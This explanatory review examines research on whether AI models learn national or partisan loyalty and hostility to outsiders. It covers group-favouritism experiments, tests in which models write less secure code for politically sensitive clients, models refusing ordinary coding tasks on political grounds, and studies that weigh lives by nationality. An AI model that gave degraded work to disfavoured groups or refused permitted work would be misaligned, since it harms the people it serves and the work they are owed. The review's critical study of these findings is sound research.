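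After training on partisan posts, the Republican version of the smallest GPT-2 model completed "They are" by calling Democrats evil, and the Democratic version compared people to "despicable" Trump supporters. The prompt contained nothing political, so the models had learned to associate "they" with the other party. But partisan posts often insult the other side, so a model can learn these insults directly from its data, and the result isn't evidence that loyalty turns into hostility by itself.

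The researchers came closer to testing that by filtering the posts. They trained the smallest GPT-2 model on the data after removing half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both. Removing half made little difference. Removing all of one kind reduced the bias more, and removing all of both kinds reduced it to about the original model's level or below, with solidarity close to 1.

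The most informative version for national loyalty kept the praise of "us" and removed the attacks on "them". The 2023 preprint by Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues reports that a Republican model trained this way still wrote slightly more negatively about "them" than the original model did. This could mean that loyalty without insults still produces a little hostility, or that the filter missed some insults. The filter looked for sentences containing words such as "they" and used a dictionary to decide which of those sentences were negative, so a sentence that attacked Democrats by name without such a pronoun would have stayed in the data.

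Norland's newspapers and intelligence reports may contain many sentences that present Sudrians as a threat. If a government supplier trained a model on them unfiltered, the model would probably learn to write about Sudrians in the same way. Removing the crudest of these sentences might do less than expected, since half of them were enough to keep most of the effect in GPT-2. These results are much less certain to apply to current assistants, because the largest model in the experiment had only 3 billion parameters and none was a modern chatbot.

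### Assigning a party in the prompt

A developer can also give a model an identity in the prompt. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o that it was a Republican who wanted fewer government services, or a Democrat who wanted more. They then asked it to rate its agreement with six Republican and six Democratic statements, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), and repeated each question 100 times.

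| Identity in the prompt | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | +2.43 |
| Republican | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | +2.84 |

Dong, Chin and colleagues define out-group bias as the change in a model's agreement with the other party's statements when it is given a party identity. The Republican identity reduced agreement with Democratic statements by 2.97 and raised agreement with Republican ones by 2.43. The Democratic identity reduced agreement with Republican statements by about 1.0 and raised agreement with Democratic ones by 0.41. The researchers conclude that out-group bias is at least as strong as in-group favouritism.

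The difference in size may come from the scale. GPT-4o started at +2.43 on the Democratic statements, so the Democratic identity could raise its agreement by at most 0.57. The identity produced 72% of that possible increase, and 69% of the possible increase in disagreement with Republican statements. For the Republican identity, the two shares are 54% and 55%. Measured this way, each identity's shifts for and against are almost equal.

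More importantly, rejecting a party's policies is different from mistreating its members. The two sets of statements also oppose each other, so a model playing a convinced Republican would be inconsistent if it kept agreeing with both. Part of the effect also came from the policy descriptions in the prompt, since the party label alone had a much smaller effect. The earlier study by Dong, Zhunis and colleagues also measured responses to values rather than treatment of people. They gave ChatGPT an individualist or collectivist persona and found that its rejection of the opposite values was on average three times as strong as its added support for the persona's own. Applied to nations, these experiments show that a model told it is Norlandish might reject Sudria's claim to an island, which is partiality, but they can't show how it would treat a Sudrian fisherman.

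### Arbitrary groups

Psychologists often study group bias by sorting people into arbitrary groups, such as by which of two abstract painters they prefer. Because members have no real reason to favour their own group, any favouritism must come from the division itself. Several research teams have repeated these experiments with agents, which are models set up to make a series of decisions.

The best recent evidence comes from *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), which tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Chen put eight agents into two randomly named groups, such as Blue and Gold. An agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen measured favouritism as the points the agent gave to its own group minus the points it gave to the other.

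In most earlier studies the agent couldn't keep any points, and in that setup a group label alone often caused very large favouritism. When Chen let the agents keep points for themselves, the label's effect fell in all twelve models that had shown a large one, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. Just deleting a sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing also made all-or-nothing splits much rarer in GPT-4.1 mini, the model she examined. When an agent gives up nothing by favouring its team, it may do so partly because the prompt seems to suggest it.

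The history that agents had seen affected their favouritism far more than the group label did. Chen wrote ten-round histories in which each group favoured itself, everyone split the points evenly, or the agent's own group favoured the other one. She then let the agents divide points that they could also keep. The table shows seven of the eighteen models. The first two columns give the effect of the label alone, and the other three give favouritism after each history.

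| Model | Label, giving is free | Label, giving is costly | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 8.23 | 1.18 | −8.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 |
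| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

All eighteen models gave more to the other group after seeing their own group do so, whereas a model with a fixed attachment to its own group should favour it in every column. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to the behaviour they had observed. GPT-6 Astra appeared unbiased when it played with copies of itself, because the copies all began by splitting evenly and so saw only even splits. When given a history of groups favouring themselves, it favoured its own group too. Opus 5.5 is the most reassuring case, since it copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism.

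How individuals had treated the agent could matter more than which group they belonged to. When a member of the agent's own group had always been stingy to it and an outsider had always been generous, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models rewarded the outsider. The four smallest models still favoured their own group.

Chen also tested something close to adversary framing, in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. This had no consistent effect on favouritism, which rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1. GPT-6 Astra reported feeling closer to its group but continued to treat members it had never met exactly as before. An enemy's attacks that appear only in the prompt may therefore not be enough to make a model treat everyone on the other side worse.

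These results still measure favouritism better than hostility, because an agent could leave an outsider with nothing but couldn't take points away. The size of the effects also depends on how the prompt is worded. One plainer version removed the effect of history in some of the smaller and mid-sized models, though nine stronger models showed it under all four wordings.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) let agents reduce outsiders' payoffs. The 64 agents chose among thirteen columns of payoffs for two other participants. Lower-numbered columns gave more to the first participant and less to the second. When both participants belonged to the same group, the agents chose a column near the middle, averaging about 6.8. When only the first belonged to the agent's own group, they chose lower-numbered columns.

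How much lower the average column was depended on how much outsiders lost for each point the agent's own side gained. It was 4.67 when outsiders lost about twice what the agent's side gained, 4.17 when loss and gain were equal, and 2.84 when outsiders lost half as much. The agents favoured their own side most when doing so did outsiders the least damage per point gained. This looks more like favouritism than hostility, because agents that wanted to hurt outsiders should have favoured their own side most when the damage was greatest. But they did accept real losses for outsiders. In the harshest set of payoffs, column 5 gives the insider 4 points and takes 5 from the outsider, while the middle column would have left both at zero. The agents had no stake of their own, and Chen's results suggest that the bias might have been smaller if they had stood to lose something themselves.

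Some models sometimes refuse to divide resources by group. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, refused in up to 23.8% of cases and showed modest favouritism when it did answer. Adding an agreeable or disagreeable personality to the prompt cut refusals in the same condition to about 2%. These were personalities rather than group identities, but a model playing a Norland officer might similarly become more willing to sort people by nationality.

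### Whose answers a model believes

Group identity can also affect what a model accepts as true. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave twelve openly available models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. When no groups were mentioned, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, which provides a neutral baseline that most of the other experiments lack.

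| Groups | Mistake came from own group | Mistake came from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green teams | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI systems and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

With the coloured teams, most of the effect was distrust of outsiders. When the groups were AI systems and humans, most of it was extra trust in other AI systems. The models also trusted humans less than the baseline, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. So the same models favoured their own group in both cases, but whether they also clearly distrusted the other group depended on who was in it. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that models, like people, can favour their own group without being hostile to outsiders.

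Distrusting outsiders made the models more accurate here because the outsiders were wrong. But when the model's own group made the mistake and one outsider gave the correct answer, the models followed their group 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% when nobody disagreed. A Norland model might similarly be more likely to accept a false official casualty figure after a Sudrian source gives the true one. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, most of these group effects disappeared, although a small difference remained between the coloured teams.

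### When the outsiders are human

When Wang, Gu and colleagues repeated their experiment but told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the bias disappeared. The average columns for the three sets of payoffs were 6.73, 6.72 and 6.95, almost the same as when both recipients came from one group. The researchers suggest that models learn group bias from human text but have also learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which suppresses the bias when a human is involved.

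This could be good news for foreign civilians. If models have learned a general norm against giving people less than their fair share, that norm should protect Sudrians as well as Norlanders, and national-loyalty training would have to overcome it before a model discriminated against foreigners.

However, the experiment compared AI systems with humans, whereas national loyalty divides humans from one another. Post-training teaches assistants to serve people, so a model may have learned not to put AI systems ahead of humans without learning anything about how to treat different groups of humans. By contrast, the partisan models wrote with contempt about people, and Qwen took sides between countries. Wang and colleagues didn't test an agent playing a human in one of two human groups, which would have been much closer to the national case.

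Soffer and colleagues' result for human participants also has more than one possible explanation. They suggest that training models to respect human input may protect people from the distrust that models show other outsiders. Alternatively, models may already treat unnamed participants in a study as human, so calling them human changes little.

The restraint may also be fragile. Wang and colleagues found that the bias returned when they led the agents to believe that the other participants weren't really human. The language in training data might have a similar effect on how a model treats Sudrians. Military documents often call people targets, assets or hostile elements, and a model trained on such language may be less likely to apply whatever it has learned about treating people fairly. This is speculation, but it gives a developer a reason to check how the training data refers to foreigners.

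### Identities in prompts and identities in weights

Apart from the partisan-post experiment, all of these studies gave the identity in a prompt, and a model may treat such an identity as a role. Chen's agents rarely accepted a free offer to change groups, and those running on eight of the fifteen OpenAI models never did. But when she wrote a continuation in which an agent had moved to a new group, fourteen of the fifteen models favoured strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one. A model whose loyalty to Norland exists only in its system prompt might likewise become loyal to Sudria if someone rewrote the prompt.

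A loyalty trained into the weights could outlast such a rewrite. It could also work differently, because an agent with a history in its prompt can look up who favoured whom, while a trained model may retain only a general tendency to treat one group better. Prompt-based tests are therefore an unreliable guide to trained loyalty. For instance, when Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a few right-leaning examples in a prompt, they saw almost none of the spread that fine-tuning on the same data caused.

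If conformity works in a similar way during training, Chen's findings suggest that a dataset in which Norland officials help Norlanders and ignore Sudrians would teach a norm of ignoring Sudrians, even if it contained no insults. If the officials argued for Norland but still treated Sudrian civilians decently, the dataset would teach a different norm. Hu and colleagues' filtering experiment offers some support for this, since what the models learned about "them" depended heavily on which sentences stayed in the data. But the experiment used small models that predate current assistants, and it measured the tone of their sentences rather than how they treated anyone.

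## Can a political line in training worsen unrelated work for disfavoured groups?

CrowdStrike, a US company that sells security products, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), found that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned groups or places that are politically sensitive in China. This is close to the invented case of the Sudrian hospital that gets worse software.

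The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Each prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Most prompts also named a client, a place or group, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These additions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code. Each model received every task five times in each of 121 versions of the prompt, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

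Another language model acted as the judge, rating the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when compared with a CrowdStrike analyst's ratings of 85 answers. That sample has less than one answer per version of the prompt, so it is too small to show whether the judge made more mistakes for some clients than for others.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no client or place, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The rise is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms (8.2 ÷ 19), which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. R1 received each version of the prompt 250 times, so the difference is about 20 extra vulnerable programs.

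Some of the failures were serious. When CrowdStrike asked for code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into the program, handled user data unsafely and wrote invalid PHP. It wrote a secure version when the prompt didn't mention the client. In a follow-up, R1 built a web app for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-western China, with an administrators' page that anyone could open. Every repetition of this test produced severe flaws, while websites for a football fan club had milder ones. But the Uyghur prompt combined several sensitive references, and CrowdStrike doesn't give comparable rates for the fan club.

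### Refusals and the official line

R1 refused in 45% of cases to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Western models almost always wrote the code. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in the refused cases this reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, often with pieces of code. Sometimes the reasoning mentioned that Falun Gong was a sensitive group and then returned to the technical problem. The final answer was only a one-line apology. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without the filters that DeepSeek's website might add, so the tendency to refuse must be in the weights.

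Chinese law gives developers a reason to train models on an official line. Article 4.1 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, as CrowdStrike quotes it, requires services to "adhere to core socialist values". The law also prohibits content that could incite subversion, endanger national security or undermine national unity. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator must approve every generative AI service available in the country.

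The effect on political answers is easy to see. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Alibaba's Qwen, when asked about forced labour camps for Uyghurs, denied that there were any. But none of these requirements calls for insecure code, so if political training did make R1's code worse, that was probably a side effect.

CrowdStrike also thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train R1 to write bad code. It suggests emergent misalignment instead. In this account, R1 learned the official line, came to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, and then behaved badly when those words appeared. CrowdStrike acknowledges it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause.

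Calling this emergent misalignment stretches the term's usual meaning. The models trained on insecure code became malicious towards users in general, whereas R1 supposedly does worse work only for certain clients. The persona account could still explain it, since a character who repeats official denunciations of a group might also do careless work for its members. But such a character might be more likely to refuse openly, as R1 often did for Falun Gong.

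### Other explanations

The Tibet figure may partly reflect selection. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) objects that CrowdStrike may have picked an especially bad case, since the company gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other clients in Tibet. A rough calculation supports this concern. If the 19% and 27.2% rates each come from 250 independent answers, chance alone would produce a rise at least this large in about 1.5% of comparisons. Among 120 modified prompts, about two would show such a rise even if no modification had any effect.

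CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet each led to significantly less secure code. This would be much stronger evidence than the single Tibet example if CrowdStrike combined many kinds of client to test it, but it doesn't publish the rates or the tests behind the claim.

The model may also do worse on any unusual prompt, and few people write PayPal code for an industrial control system in Tibet. The best comparison would be the same control system in a remote place that isn't politically sensitive, such as Bhutan, but apart from the United States, all the places on CrowdStrike's list are sensitive in China. The 19% baseline comes from prompts that mention neither a client nor a place, so some of the rise could come from mentioning an industrial control system rather than Tibet.

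Partial refusal could have two effects. A model that is close to refusing might write a shorter or less careful program. Refusals might also change which tasks are left to score. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with vulnerable code 10% of the time, and half are hard, with vulnerable code 28% of the time. The average is 19%. Now suppose the model refuses 45% of all requests, and that all of these are easy ones. The remaining answers would be vulnerable about 26% of the time:

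(5% × 10% + 50% × 28%) ÷ 55% ≈ 26%

The model would not have written any program worse than before. These numbers are invented, and real refusals would be less lopsided. But CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it scored refusals or how often R1 refused the Tibetan clients.

Negative associations could also come from pre-training rather than from an official line. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* describes CrowdStrike tests in which code for the Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws. Text from almost any country describes the Islamic State negatively, so a model could associate it with harm without Chinese political training. There might also be good reason for a model to withhold competent help from a terrorist group. These explanations don't fit the results for Tibetans or Uyghurs very well, unless the model was trained on a lot of hostile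 text about them.

Another CrowdStrike result counts against a pre-training explanation. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, a process called distillation. This model often had even more extreme biases than R1. Since an American company pre-trained Llama, the smaller model may have picked up the bias from R1's answers. Testing the original Llama on the same prompts would help to confirm this, but CrowdStrike didn't publish that comparison.

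Distillation doesn't always pass on a political line. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the AI company CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a later model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps. CTGT's model said there was. CTGT built it for financial reasoning, so the answers it was trained on may have contained little about China.

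### Attempts to repeat the result

An independent attempt to replicate the R1 result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the forum user gersonkroiz describes several tests with two of CrowdStrike's sensitive references and a neutral control. The first test used 20 tasks with five attempts at each, and a language model rated the code from 1 to 5. Neither reference made a noticeable difference to the ratings. A simpler judge, which answered specific yes-or-no security questions, also found no noticeable difference.

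These two tests are weaker evidence than they may seem. With only 100 answers per client, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would be statistically significant less than a third of the time. The judge in the first test also rated about 85% of the ordinary answers as vulnerable, so the sensitive references could not raise the rate much further. A rate that high means that either the tasks and the judge were much stricter than CrowdStrike's, or R1's code is usually insecure.

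A further test also showed no noticeable difference. It used 282 samples from an existing set of security problems and checked the code with a program that scans for known flaws, rather than a language model's judgement. R1 also solved ordinary programming problems normally when the client was linked to Falun Gong, and began to refuse only when the prompt described the group as terrorist. Gersonkroiz cautions that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the replicators had no security background. These results make a large, general effect less likely, but they don't rule out a modest one.

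In May 2026, the US government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton tested later models. The main client in its *What's in America's Code?* is a US federal agency rather than a group in conflict with Beijing. This is closer to the question of disregard for foreigners, since most Tibetans and Uyghurs are Chinese citizens. The company compared security flaws with and without a mention of the agency, and measured how often models refused US government programming tasks on subjects sensitive to China, such as tracking Chinese hackers. Fox News gives the model names for most of the changes in the first column.

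| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals of China-related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

The effect was very small in DeepSeek's newer model. This isn't a replication of CrowdStrike's result, though, because Booz Allen doesn't publish security scores for Tibetan or Falun Gong clients. Kimi, another Chinese model, refused about a third of the sensitive tasks but wrote equally secure code for the US agency. According to Help Net Security, Kimi's code had the fewest vulnerabilities overall, fewer than Claude's. A model can evidently follow a political line without doing worse work for a foreign government.

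Qwen's 130% rise seems to come from one task, an administrators' console, which the researchers repeated at most 15 times per client. Refusals also limit these results. Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. The company describes the results as a snapshot from a single experiment and found no evidence of backdoors or deliberate sabotage. It isn't neutral, since it also recommends that the US government block Chinese models by default.

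Booz Allen's refusal tests paired tasks about China with matching tasks about Russia, such as building a tool to detect a Chinese or a Russian hacking group. If a model helps against Russia but not against China, it is protecting China rather than rejecting American users in general. The company claims that the Chinese models complied with every Russian version and refused every Chinese one. That can't be right for DeepSeek, which refused only 8% of the China-related tasks, though the models may still have refused the Chinese versions more often.

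The reasoning behind one MiniMax answer gives some support to the partial-refusal explanation. The model considered refusing an air-defence task because of a rule against military work, then wrote the code anyway, with more errors than usual. But the rule concerned weapons, not China, and one example can't show how often such hesitation leads to poor code.

### Where the official line comes from

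If political training affects R1's code, its political answers should also show signs of that training. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) asked eight models and chatbots 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the answer's average distance from the other models' answers to the same question. A separate language model also rated the answers for evasion and censorship.

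The version of R1 on DeepSeek's own website diverged clearly from the other models, but not on 100 questions about sensitive US topics. This suggests that the official line mostly affects Chinese subjects rather than politics in general. The one exception was that R1 also diverged on questions about censorship by Meta, which have no obvious connection to China. Most of the comparison models were Western, so the audit can't show whether R1 would stand out among Chinese models.

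The version of R1 hosted by Amazon didn't diverge on Chinese topics. Either DeepSeek's website adds something to the model, such as filters or hidden instructions, or the two versions have different weights. This complicates CrowdStrike's explanation, because the company tested the downloaded model, and filters on a website couldn't have affected the code it wrote. But the Falun Gong refusals show that some political behaviour remains in the downloaded weights. An average over 100 questions could miss refusals limited to a few topics.

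*R1dacted* (2025) used a much larger set of 10,030 prompts that R1 tends to censor, and tested them on DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 also censored its answers, but much less often. Because the prompts were chosen for being censored by R1, almost any other model would have looked less censored, so the difference doesn't show that R1's later training added most of the censorship.

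Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for the official line inside smaller models. They compared the activations of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on the same text, using software that splits activations into features, some reserved for each model and the rest shared. They call one of Qwen's own features "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party.

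Qwen normally refused a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model wrote something like propaganda, and when they weakened it, the answer became more truthful. Across 30 prompts, adjusting the feature greatly changed how much Qwen agreed with the party's positions but barely changed how much Llama did. The researchers found a similar feature in a small DeepSeek model. But DeepSeek built that model on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so the feature may have come from Qwen, and its presence doesn't show that the full R1 has one.

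Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it made the model assert American superiority. Strengthening a national feature could also make Qwen bring up the Chinese Communist Party, or Llama praise America, in response to prompts about other countries. The researchers make no claim about whether such features come from deliberate training or from the text in the models' training data. They also didn't test whether the features affect code.

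### Removing the official line

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports the closest thing to a causal test. Luria's company, Hirundo, had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder build a web service for storing users' secrets, changing only the client between requests. Hirundo counted an app as hackable only if a working attack broke into it, which is a better measure than a language model's opinion of the code.

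According to the Russian news report *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), 70% of the apps Alibaba's AI model wrote for a US defence contractor were hackable, compared with 59% for a Chinese one, a relative difference of 19%. With 190 apps for each client, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. Hirundo highlights three such gaps but could have compared several other pairs of clients, so the true uncertainty is greater.

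Like the Norland aid officer's two extra boxes, this gap could reflect favouritism or worse treatment. Qwen may have written especially secure code for the Chinese contractor or especially insecure code for the American one. A second comparison, against neutral clients, helps distinguish the two. When the prompt also asked for secure code, the US contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than the neutral clients' apps. This suggests worse treatment, but Hirundo built only 70 apps for the US contractor in this test.

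Hirundo then retrained the model to remove its agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and repeated the tests. The gaps disappeared, and the retrained model built working apps on ten other tasks as often as the original did. If these results hold up, they would be good evidence that the political line and the worse code are connected and that a developer could remove both together.

Luria claims the result proves that the vulnerability is in the weights, but it doesn't prove that the political line caused the vulnerability. Any substantial retraining might have made the model less sensitive to the client's name. To rule this out, Hirundo would need to retrain another copy just as heavily on something unrelated to China and check whether the gaps remained. Hirundo also sells this kind of retraining. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026)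 found no independent replication as of 1 November 2026.

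## Do models discount the lives of foreign civilians?

Qwen's preference for China in disputes and its apparently weaker code for a US defence contractor don't show how much weight it gives to foreign lives. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure this in any model. The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety in the United States, had models choose between pairs of outcomes. They used the choices to calculate how many lives in one country counted as much as one life in another, and they call this ratio an exchange rate.

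GPT-4o, an American model, gave American lives the least weight of the eleven countries in the test. A preference for its home country would produce the opposite result, but it's less clear what the ratios between the countries' weights mean.

### From choices to an exchange rate

Mazeika and colleagues gave each model two outcomes, presented as observations about the world, asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and told it to answer only A or B. For example, one option might be that 600 people from one country survive a terminal illness, and the other that 500 people from another country do. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, they report asking each question ten times in each order, because a model with no clear preference often picks the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o tended to choose A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet B. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into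 an even split, which counts as indifference.

The researchers then converted the choices into numbers called utilities. They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the two means differ by 0.5 and the variances add to 1, the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean about 69% of the time. Software adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible.

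Finally, the researchers fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of lives, b is the utility of a single life, and a is the slope, or how quickly utility rises with N. Because the curve is logarithmic, doubling the number of lives always adds the same utility, whether from one to two or from 1,000 to 2,000. The curves often fitted the data very well, and the researchers left out groups whose curves didn't.

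Suppose a model's utilities are 1.0 + 0.5 ln N for Norland lives and 0.8 + 0.5 ln N for Sudrian lives. One Norland life has a utility of 1.0. To find the number of Sudrian lives with the same utility:

0.8 + 0.5 ln N = 1.0

ln N = 0.4

N = e^0.4 ≈ 1.49

One Norland life therefore counts as much as about 1.49 Sudrian lives. Because the slopes are equal, this ratio is the same for any number of lives, so 100 Norland lives count as much as about 149 Sudrian lives. If the slopes differed, the ratio would depend on the number of lives. With a Sudrian slope of 0.4, for example, one Norland life would count as much as 1.65 Sudrian lives, but 100 Norland lives would count as much as about 521 Sudrian lives.

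The exchange rate also depends heavily on how much the model responds to the number of people saved. If the gap between one Norlander and one Sudrian stays at 0.2 but both slopes fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the rate rises from 1.49 to about 7.4 (e^2). A high exchange rate can therefore come from a weak preference between nationalities in a model that hardly distinguishes between saving ten people and saving a hundred.

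### GPT-4o's ranking

GPT-4o ranked lives by country in this order, from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. It weighted one Japanese life about the same as ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny having such a preference if asked directly.

GPT-4o's choices in general were far from random. Utilities fitted to its choices among 500 varied outcomes predicted 92.0% of the choices the researchers had held back from the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a baseline that answered at random. The largest models also rarely contradicted themselves by preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x.

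The ranking runs roughly from the poorest country to the richest. GPT-4o may have learned from writing about charity and global health that people in poor countries have a stronger claim to assistance, which would be different from hostility towards Americans.

### What the question measures

Much of the criticism of this method concerns the wording of the question. Researchers ask the model which state of the world is better, but don't say that choosing one group means letting the other die. Someone who values every life equally could therefore think the recovery of 500 Sudrians is better news than the recovery of 500 Norlanders. If Norland's hospitals are well equipped and Sudria's can rarely treat the illness, the Sudrians' recovery suggests that Sudria's hospitals have improved.

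The lead author has said informally that the team meant to compare states of the world. He also said that the ratios changed little when they added a phrase explaining that the people would otherwise die, which was meant to rule out an effect of health care.

Stating what happens to both groups makes a bigger difference. When a critic reran the team's released code with options that said one group lived and the other died, GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to about 1.7. The model still ranked Nigerian lives above Japanese ones, and American lives below them.

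GPT-4o has also rated lives as equally valuable when the possible answers included a neutral one. Having to break ties can't fully explain the original result, because a model that valued all lives equally should still choose the larger group whenever the numbers differ. The neutral option may let the model give a socially acceptable answer, while the forced choice brings out a preference it would otherwise deny. But the lead author has also said that letting models reason before they choose brings the rates much closer to 1. A quick one-letter answer isn't obviously better evidence of a model's values than a reasoned one, especially if a military user would normally receive the reasoned answer.

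Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities were stable by translating the questions, adding typing errors, rewording the request, changing the option labels and placing the questions after long software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. This is good evidence that the general ranking of outcomes is stable, but weaker evidence for any particular exchange rate. The outcomes in their main experiments vary so widely, from a ceramic mug to an asteroid impact, that the correlation could stay high even if the gap between the values placed on Japanese and American lives changed a lot.

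A preference in these questions might also have little effect on what a model does. The researchers tested this with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore predict some free-form answers, but they may not predict whether a model would recommend an air strike, because it would have far more context for that decision.

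### Newer models

*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous writer Arctotherium, applies a similar method to newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast. It compares lives by race, sex, religion and immigration status, but not by country. It reports that GPT-5 treated most racial groups almost equally but valued white people's lives about one-twentieth as much as those of other groups. Only Grok 4 Fast came close to equality on both race and sex.

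These results are self-published, and their author has strong political opinions about them. They may also have the same wording problem, so the large ratios deserve as much caution as GPT-4o's.

The results on immigration status come closest to the question of nationality. GPT-5 valued most kinds of immigrants two to three times as much as native-born Americans, and Claude Haiku 4.5 valued undocumented immigrants more than 40 times as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 was the only one that preferred native-born Americans, valuing them 4.33 times as much as skilled immigrants. These results show no sign that American models favour Americans. But immigrants living in the United States are a poor substitute for civilians in a foreign war, and the results may reflect the American political debate over words such as "undocumented".

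Some of the figures are also hard to take literally. Haiku is estimated to value undocumented immigrants about 7,000 times as much as US immigration officers. It may well have a real preference between the two groups, but the logarithmic curve could account for much of the ratio's size, for the reason the Norland example shows.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between countries on the newer models, so GPT-4o's ranking is weak evidence about the models governments are buying now.

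### Moving towards equality

A ranking like GPT-4o's creates a problem for anyone testing national-loyalty training, because a large shift towards the favoured nation need not mean disregard for foreigners. Suppose a model counts ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, and a supplier's training changes this to one for one. The shift towards the United States is large, but the model now values both groups equally, so it would be odd to call this disregard for the Japanese. A much smaller shift would be more worrying if a model that began with equal values ended up counting one Norland life as 1.49 Sudrian lives.

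A developer therefore needs to know how the model values the two groups relative to each other after training, as well as how much training changed this. An exchange rate compares only two groups, so it can't show whether the model came to value Norlanders more or Sudrians less. As with the aid officer's boxes of food, a baseline would help. Here, the baseline would be people whose nationality the prompt doesn't mention.

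Training can change the choices that these rates are calculated from. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. For each question, a larger Llama model played six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, and their votes were the training target. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

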